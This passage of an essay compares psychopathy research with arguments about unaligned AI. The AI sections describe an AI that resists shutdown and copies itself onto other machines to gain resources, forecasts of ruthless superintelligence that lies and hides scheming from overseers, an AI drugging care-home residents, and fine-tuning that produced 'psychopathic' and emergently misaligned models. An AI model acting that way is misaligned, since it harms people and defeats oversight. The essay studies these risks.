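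Byrnes could fairly answer that resting measures don't test his theory, which concerns the split-second jump in arousal when someone notices another person. A man could have an ordinary heart rate in a waiting room and still not react when a child starts crying. A more relevant finding is that people with psychopathy show weaker heart-rate and skin-conductance responses when they expect something stressful, such as a mild electric shock. Dolan (2026), in *What if psychopathic behavior stems from a surprisingly basic physical glitch?*, reports this from a review by Philip Deming and Clare Shaffer, who think the root problem may lie in how the brain senses and regulates the body rather than in empathy or emotion. Their idea is similar to Byrnes's. But a shock threatens the person himself, so a weak response to expecting one suggests a general lack of fear as much as a lack of concern for others.

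Doubts about low arousal go back to at least 1977, when the review *Psychopathy and arousal* concluded that arousal in psychopaths was more variable than in other people, not simply lower. Byrnes thinks that people diagnosed with antisocial personality disorder fall into two groups, one with something like an anger disorder and one with constitutionally low arousal. His hypothesis is only about the second group. A study that combined the two might find widely varying arousal with an ordinary average. This distinction makes the hypothesis more plausible but harder to refute, unless researchers can identify the low-arousal group by something other than its callousness.

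### The problem of cruelty

If low arousal acts as a shared multiplier on sympathy and spite, it should shrink the pleasure of seeing an enemy suffer as well as the displeasure of seeing a friend suffer. People with psychopathy should then be indifferent to others rather than cruel.

Foulkes and colleagues (2014) found a different pattern when they asked 505 people what they enjoyed about being with others. People with more psychopathic traits reported more enjoyment of treating others callously and less enjoyment of friendly interaction, which the researchers called "inverted" social reward. In a second sample of 110, people with strong interpersonal psychopathic traits responded comparatively faster for social rewards than for money. The researchers suggested that these people may especially value admiration. Weak Approval Reward predicts the opposite, although reaction times are a very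 indirect measure of what someone values.

Byrnes separates prestige, which depends on being liked or admired, from dominance, which depends on being feared. He thinks the desire for prestige comes mainly from Approval Reward, and he expects it to be weak in the sociopaths he has in mind unless prestige is useful to them for some other purpose. The desire for dominance, he thinks, comes from a different drive, which may be strong in some of them. A bully might therefore enjoy his victim's fear without caring whether anyone likes or admires him.

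However, Byrnes's 2024 essay links the drive to be feared to physiological arousal too, so low arousal should weaken the pleasure of dominance as well. He could drop that link, or suppose that the drive starts out unusually strong in some people, but either change would be made to fit the evidence.

He has a simpler defence. Teasing someone may be fun for reasons other than spite, such as the excitement or the laugh it gets from others. If the fun is worth +1 and sympathy for the victim −3, most people will not enjoy it overall. At one-tenth arousal, the sympathy is worth only −0.3 and the total is +0.7, so a callous person can enjoy cruelty more than others do despite feeling less spite. This would account for the questionnaire results but not for an active wish to see people suffer. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to find out whether people with psychopathy will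 give something up to hurt someone when they gain no excitement, audience or advantage from it.

### What twins and adopted children show

Callousness could also come from upbringing, in which case psychopathy would be weak evidence about inborn drives. Researchers usually check this with twin studies. Identical twins share essentially all their genes, and fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If a trait correlates at 0.7 in identical twins and 0.4 in fraternal twins, a standard estimate of heritability is twice the difference, or 60 per cent.

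Viding and colleagues (2005) applied a version of this method to teachers' ratings of seven-year-olds, starting from 3,687 pairs of twins. Among children with extreme callous-unemotional traits, genes accounted for 67 per cent of the difference between the group's average and that of other children, and the shared home environment accounted for none of it. Antisocial behaviour was 81 per cent heritable in children who had these traits but only 30 per cent in those who did not. Moore and colleagues (2019) reviewed the genetic research and found heritability estimates of 36 to 67 per cent for callous-unemotional traits, so the 2005 figure is at the top of the range.

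Adoption studies separate genes from upbringing more directly. Hyde and colleagues (2016) followed 561 adoptive families and found that toddlers showed more callous-unemotional behaviour if their biological mothers had a history of antisocial behaviour, even though these mothers had little or no contact with them. Toddlers whose adoptive mothers gave them more praise and encouragement showed less of this behaviour, and the inherited risk had less effect on those who received a lot. In a study of 227 pairs of identical twins, Waller and colleagues (2018) found that the twin who received harsher and less warm parenting tended to have more callous-unemotional traits. The twins' genes cannot explain that difference, though a colder child may provoke harsher treatment.

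These studies make it hard to argue that callousness comes purely from bad upbringing, but they do not show what the genes do. Reading ability is also strongly heritable, yet no one has an evolved reading circuit, because writing is only a few thousand years old. The relevant genes affect more general abilities that reading depends on. Similarly, a gene could make a child callous by making him fearless, so that scolding does not bother him and he learns less from it. Heritability also measures only how much genes contribute to differences between people. Almost everybody is born with ten fingers, and most people who have fewer lost them in accidents, so the number of fingers has low heritability even though genes control how fingers develop. A twin study would likewise not detect an inborn kindness circuit that was equally strong in everyone.

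### Other accounts of where kindness comes from

Waller and Wagner (2019) trace callous-unemotional traits to two broader weaknesses. A child with low sensitivity to threat is not much troubled by punishment or other people's fear. A child with low affiliative reward gets little pleasure from closeness, such as cuddling, shared laughter or a parent's warmth. In their model, the combination produces callousness. A child with only one of these weaknesses still either enjoys company, and so has a reason to keep other people happy, or worries about getting into trouble.

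This account depends on inborn drives as much as Byrnes's does, but neither of its two drives is a drive to be kind. A child could become kind because kindness keeps people close and avoids frightening trouble, and could later come to value it for itself. The two theories make different predictions about bold, affectionate children. If Byrnes is right that low arousal weakens both sympathy and approval, children whose arousal rises little in response to anything should tend to be callous even if they love company. Waller and Wagner would expect many of them to turn out kind. Their model also more easily explains the weak responses to electric shock and Hyde's finding that a warm adoptive mother can offset inherited risk. It does not readily explain the enjoyment of cruelty, since low fear and low affection would make a person detached rather than spiteful.

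Jacob Cannell, a programmer and entrepreneur who writes about AI and the brain, thinks that people learn most of their social motives. In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, he derives curiosity, fun and the desire for status from a general drive for empowerment, which is roughly a drive to keep many options open. Byrnes disputed this in *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* (2022), which includes Cannell's replies. Cannell argues that a baby tries to control whatever affects her, first her own limbs and soon what her parents think, because their beliefs determine what she is allowed to do. He thinks the desire to impress people grows out of this, without any inborn drive for status. Byrnes finds that implausible. People who are quick to take revenge may benefit because others learn not to cross them, but he thinks they are vengeful by temperament and have usually never worked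 out the advantage.

Psychopathy fits Cannell's view of status rather well. We would expect people who want influence but have little sympathy to charm and manipulate others, and to value admiration for what it brings them, much as Foulkes and colleagues suggested. Byrnes has to treat psychopathic people's interest in admiration as a means to something else, or as a desire for dominance.

Cannell and Byrnes are closer on kindness than their dispute suggests. Cannell attributes love and altruism to mechanisms that are separate from empowerment and that evolved to align people with their families and allies. Byrnes, in his more recent *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, starts with Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward in designing a kinder AGI and would leave out the two rewards that concern enemies. Cannell would expect an AGI to develop an interest in status on its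 own, but neither he nor Byrnes thinks that curiosity and a talent for influencing people would be enough to make it care about them.

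## Is an unaligned AI like a psychopath?

Like a psychopath, an unaligned AI could know what people feel and what their norms forbid without being moved by either. This is the strongest similarity between them. The comparison works less well for planning, learning from punishment and what the agent wants from other people. It also fits the AI that Byrnes fears better than it fits today's language models.

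### From the chess robot to the antisocial robot

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the comparison well known in a 2008 talk, published as Omohundro (2009), *AGI-08 Talk*. He asked his audience to imagine a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It can't play if it is switched off, so it will resist being switched off. More computing power would improve its game, so it will break into other machines and copy itself onto them. Omohundro concluded that it would act like a sociopath obsessed with chess. The robot would do this even though nobody made it hostile, because extra resources help with almost any goal and the goal of playing chess gives it no reason to care whom it hurts in getting them.

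Omohundro wrote in a paper that AIs without explicit goals to the contrary are "likely to behave like human sociopaths in their pursuit of resources". Mark Waser, another AI researcher, replied the same year that humans show the opposite. He argued that any agent with enough foresight will see that ignoring everyone else's interests works only until others join forces against it. Fox and Shulman asked in 2010 what would happen if the AI were too powerful for others to threaten.

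In *Implementing a Safe “Seed” Self*, Waser (2014) partly conceded the point. He still thought sociability would win eventually, because a varied group solves problems better than one enormous mind. But he accepted that a badly designed AI could be sociopathic for long enough to do harm, and that moral sense, rather than reason, holds people back. He therefore wanted to give AI moral emotions that it could not edit. His original reply was not reassuring, because a callous man with foresight, like Victor, also keeps out of trouble while his neighbours can punish him.

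In 2022 Cameron Berg, a former student of Baskin-Sommers, drew on the clinical research to propose keeping two features of psychopathy out of AI: the failure to take other people's perspective unprompted, and poor learning from punishment. Before every decision, an AI would have to predict how each possible action would affect other people and take the prediction into account. But a swindler also uses such predictions to decide what to do. Berg assumed that other people's distress would count against an action, and how heavily it counts depends on the AI's reward function, which automatic prediction doesn't change. In 2023 Christov-Moore and colleagues raised the related worry that a machine able to read people's most vulnerable states could use them for manipulation.

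### Why Byrnes expects ruthlessness

Byrnes turned the comparison into a forecast in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (February 2026). He expects every artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI far more capable than people, to be ruthless unless researchers invent new techniques.

Byrnes argues that an AI that can run innovative companies for years, or found new sciences, cannot be picking its actions at random. He sees only two realistic explanations for how it finds actions that work. One is consequentialism, meaning that the system wants certain outcomes and searches for actions that bring them about. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, tends to produce such systems. The other is imitation, in which the system learns to predict what a skilled person would do and does that.

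An AI that searches for whatever raises a score will lie and steal whenever doing so raises it most. According to Byrnes, programmers who built such systems before language models took over know this from experience. Well-meant goals also go wrong. If the AI is rewarded for making someone happy, its best plan may be to drug him by force, and a penalty for lying gives it a reason to avoid getting caught. Imitation doesn't cause this problem, because most of the people a language model imitates are not ruthless. Byrnes thinks language models owe almost all their abilities to imitation.

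Byrnes does not expect imitation to be enough for superintelligence. Humans got from the Stone Age to modern industry with the same brains and nobody to copy. He imagines sealing millions of language models in a box with a virtual world and opening it after thousands of years, and he doubts that they would have built anything like human science. They would need a way to tell good new ideas from bad ones, and he thinks only success in achieving goals can provide it. He expects that either another kind of AI will reach superintelligence first or developers will turn language models into goal-seekers, and that the AI will be ruthless in both cases. His judgement of what language models can never do is the least secure step in this argument, because they are improving quickly.

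### Could a decent character survive?

Several commenters on the essay thought Byrnes had overlooked a third possibility, that a model that starts by imitating people might acquire their scruples along with their ambitions and keep both as it becomes more capable. People also search for ways to get what they want, and most are not ruthless. One commenter put the chance of this working at over 50 per cent, provided developers keep training the model's character as it learns, though he was less sure about superintelligence.

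Byrnes answered that continued learning would dilute the good character. Suppose a model reads the diaries of a thousand people who each spend a month learning a branch of mathematics. He thinks it would learn the mathematics and the mistakes beginners make, but not how to make sense of a subject nobody has invented yet. To do that repeatedly, it would have to keep changing its internal settings, and something would have to determine which changes to keep. If that is success at tasks, the influence of human writing shrinks with every round of changes.

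The commenter replied that people learn all their lives but interpret new experience through the values they already have. An AI could likewise check each change against its existing character. This is a good reply, because the dilution argument depends on the assumption that the character has no influence over what the system learns next. If it does, the shrinking share of human writing matters much less. However, whatever rewards success will constantly push against a check that sometimes prevents the system from succeeding.

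Another commenter appealed to evolution. Our ancestors had to convince observant companions that they were trustworthy, and the easiest way was to be trustworthy. Developers can watch an AI more closely than any companion could, test it in invented situations and look inside it. Byrnes thinks a sufficiently clever agent could act honestly only when that served its goals. If developers found signs of scheming inside the AI and trained against them, they might only teach it to hide them. In his view, most people find a double life hard because it upsets them, not because it is intellectually difficult.

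Psychopathy supports each side a little. Victor shows that a person can fake affection well enough to marry. But he has to keep finding new wives, and Hare considered short marriages typical enough of psychopaths to include them in his checklist. People often seem unable to keep up the pretence, though a machine much cleverer than its overseers might keep it up for longer.

Byrnes also lists results that would count against his view. He would definitely be confused if a company trained a model from scratch on rewards, without any imitation, and it was not psychopathic. He would probably be confused if a model had been through so much reward training that its written reasoning no longer resembled any language, and it still behaved decently. He also doesn't think that a non-psychopathic AI would necessarily be safe, since plenty of people who are not sociopaths are kind to their friends and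 cruel to their enemies.

### Trait by trait

| | People with psychopathy | The goal-seeking AI of Omohundro and Byrnes |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding others | Mostly good, weaker for fear | As good as its goal requires |
| Caring about others | Less than most people | Not at all, unless someone builds it in |
| Long-term planning | Often poor | Very good |
| Learning from losses | Poor in some experiments | Good |
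| Interest in people | Money, excitement, admiration, dominance | Only as tools or obstacles |

*“All AIs are Psychopaths”?* (Nerantzi, 2025) gives the most careful defence of comparing AIs to psychopaths. Nerantzi, a legal scholar, asks whether either can deserve blame. She quotes Jack Henry Abbott, a diagnosed psychopath with a long criminal record, who wrote that he knew a whole range of emotions "only through words, reading, and in my immature imagination". A language model also learns about grief from text. Nerantzi argues that both psychopaths and AIs can recognise an emotion and respond to it correctly without feeling it. She adds that the causes differ, since a person with psychopathy is conscious and could in principle feel guilt, while nobody has shown that an AI can feel anything.

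Part of Nerantzi's evidence is weaker than she suggests. When Blair asked why it is wrong to hit a child, some psychopathic offenders answered, "It's not socially acceptable." Nerantzi takes this to mean that they see every wrong as a breach of convention, but in the later forced-choice test, total psychopathy scores did not predict this confusion. It is safer to claim that psychopaths and unaligned AIs may both know a norm and give it little weight. Even then, the AI is the more extreme case. Offenders with psychopathy respond more to other people's pain when told to empathise, but a chess robot would have no latent concern that an instruction could bring out.

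Psychopaths and unaligned AIs differ most in planning. Cleckley's patients followed no life plan, and the PCL-R gives points for impulsivity, irresponsibility, a need for stimulation and a lack of realistic long-term goals. An agent with full marks on the interpersonal and emotional items and none on the others would score 16 out of 40, which is below the average prisoner's score and far below the threshold of 30 for psychopathy.

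Nerantzi deals with this by limiting the comparison to "successful" or subclinical psychopaths, who are callous and manipulative but not erratic. She cites research by Paul Babiak and Hare that describes them as capable of strategic thinking and often successful in white-collar jobs, especially in finance. There is little data on how common they are. The comparison also risks circularity, because if researchers define successful psychopaths as callous people who are not impulsive, they cannot then discover that these people plan well. The category can show that callousness and good planning are compatible, but not that they tend to occur together.

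Byrnes attributes psychopaths' impulsivity to low arousal, which leaves people bored and hungry for excitement. If he is right, many human psychopaths do less damage than they might because they cannot stick to a plan. An AI could lack concern for others and still be able to stick to a plan.

Nerantzi herself describes a case that suggests unfeeling calculators are unusual among humans. Elliot, a patient of the neurologist Antonio Damasio, became emotionally numb after a brain tumour and surgery. He took foolish risks and could hardly choose a date for a doctor's appointment, apparently because no option felt better than another. A goal-seeking AI would avoid this problem, since its reward function already ranks the options. Omohundro also expected such an AI to remove its own inconsistencies. A person who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could drive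 in circles for ever, but a system able to rewrite itself would have good reason to correct such preferences.

Trouble **learning from punishment** has no obvious counterpart in AI either. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a penalty is a negative number, and a program can learn from minus ten as readily as from plus ten. The psychopathic men who chose badly between the duck and the raccoon had trouble avoiding losses. Byrnes worries about almost the reverse in AI, that it will learn very precisely which behaviour leads to a penalty and then find a way to do harm without getting one.

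The motives also differ. Victor wants money and comfort from other people, and some people with psychopathic traits say they enjoy treating others callously. The chess robot gains nothing from being admired or feared. It might kill people to get at their computers, but it would have no reason to torment them.

### Why sympathy is not enough

If a psychopath's problem is too little concern for others, the obvious remedy for AI is to add some. *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, Crable's article from the University of Southern California, describes Damasio's proposal for doing this. Programmers would give the AI internal variables that represent its health, and harmful actions would upset their balance. The AI should behave "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself". The proposal depends on connecting the AI's condition to other people's. Without that connection,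 the AI would only have one more reason to protect itself, and excessive self-protection is already the problem with Omohundro's chess robot.

Byrnes thinks that even a reliable connection would not be enough. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* he considers an AI that has only Sympathy Reward, and so wants people to feel good. Such an AI would pursue happiness ruthlessly. It might strap everyone to tables and put them on heroin drips, or replace humanity with something that feels pleasure more efficiently. Byrnes therefore wants to add Approval Reward, which in people leads to pride, respect for others' wishes and attachment to norms.

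Suppose an AI runs a care home, with invented numbers to show how the two rewards might interact. An ordinary day earns it +6 in sympathy, because the residents are fairly content, and +1 in approval. Keeping them all blissfully sedated would earn +10 in sympathy, so an AI with sympathy alone will sedate them. If their outrage makes approval −5, sedation totals only +5, and the AI will choose the ordinary day, which totals +7. But if it has a second drug that makes the residents adore it, approval rises to +5 while sympathy stays at +10, so the AI will drug them for a total of +15.

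Byrnes has gone back and forth on this problem, and he presents it as a debate between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist says that people stay honest partly because they can imagine getting caught. A superintelligence might be unable to imagine that, and if it wanted admiration, it could get it by brainwashing people. The optimist answers that people also care how they would look to someone who will never find out and can't be brainwashed, such as Jesus or a cartoon character. In the care home example, the AI would consider what the residents would think of the plan today, before any drug. Their outrage would still count 5 against the plan, so the AI would again choose the ordinary day.

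A strong enough drug would overcome that protection. If it raised sympathy to +13, sedation would be worth +8 and would score higher than the ordinary day despite the outrage. Byrnes lists a version of this among his main worries, that desires about outcomes will in the long run override desires to act well. He also worries that the AI may sympathise too narrowly and care no more about people than people do about bacteria, or too broadly and spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears.

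Research on psychopathy doesn't help much with these questions because it is about people who have too little concern for others, and the AI in the care home has a great deal of concern.

### What current language models show

Crable calls AI sociopathic by its very nature because it feels nothing for anyone. But language models are usually polite and helpful, whether or not they feel anything, so a lack of feeling does not by itself produce psychopathic behaviour. Byrnes attributes the models' good behaviour to imitation, since a model can reproduce what considerate people do without having whatever makes them considerate.

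In *“Dark Triad” Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) gave seven AI models from OpenAI, Google and Meta a personality questionnaire that measures psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism (a cynical readiness to manipulate people). On a scale from 1 to 5, the unmodified models averaged 2.16 for psychopathy, their lowest score of the three traits.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models, giving them a little further training on statements from a different questionnaire, each paired with the most psychopathic answer. They used 64 statements, or 44 for the OpenAI models because the other 20 broke that company's usage rules.

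| | Before | After "psychopathic" training |
|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy score (1 to 5) | 2.16 | 3.58 |
| Machiavellianism score (1 to 5) | 2.73 | 3.96 |
| Self-rated cognitive empathy (1 to 5) | 3.62 | 3.84 |
| Approved of harm that neither duty nor good consequences could justify | 22.3% | 50.2% |
| Selfish lies told, out of 3 chances | 1.03 | 1.53 |

A few dozen questionnaire answers changed how the models handled moral dilemmas and opportunities to lie, but the models still rated their understanding of other people about as highly as before. This is roughly the pattern psychologists report in psychopathy.

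It is less clear that the questionnaires measure a personality. Many of their statements concern a person's feelings or past, such as having been a bully as a child, and a language model has no childhood. Its answers may mainly reflect how its developers trained it to talk about itself. Training a model to agree with some nasty statements and then testing it on others is also a fairly weak way to check whether the training changed it deeply. The "psychopathic" models also scored higher on Machiavellianism than on psychopathy, so the training seems to have made them generally unpleasant.

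Lulla and colleagues' human data only partly support their claim that the changes closely mirror what is seen in antisocial people. They gave similar tests to 318 people. Among the 277 with complete results, low emotional empathy helped predict psychopathy scores, but lying and approval of harm added nothing. The researchers also left out the gambling and risk-taking games when they tested the models, because those games need feedback from one turn to the next. Their results therefore cannot show whether a "psychopathic" model is impulsive or a good planner, the part of the analogy that most needs testing.

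A more worrying finding is *emergent misalignment*, in which narrow training makes a model behave badly in unrelated ways. Jan Betley and colleagues found it in models they had fine-tuned on code with security flaws, or just on wrong answers. Lulla told Crable about a model that had been given the wrong capital for Germany and went on to make racist remarks and talk about killing humans. Other researchers have traced such effects to features inside the models that correspond to a "bad persona".

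This looks more like playing a villain than lacking a drive. A model trained on millions of stories can imitate how villains talk, and the narrow training seems to push it into that role. The behavior is also easy to change. When Lulla and colleagues trained the same models on the opposite answers to 64 questionnaire items, the models' scores on all three traits fell below the starting level. Callousness in people is partly heritable, and so little training would not remove it.

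These experiments do not test Byrnes's forecast about what happens when rewards take over from imitation, because the researchers trained the models to copy examples and did not use rewards. Developers already use rewards in the later stages of training, and one commenter asked Byrnes whether he would change his mind if models stayed decent once that kind of training dominated. Byrnes answered that it would depend on whether rewards had shaped a model so heavily that what it learned from people no longer made a difference. Using more computing power on rewards than on imitation would not be enough to show that, in his view.
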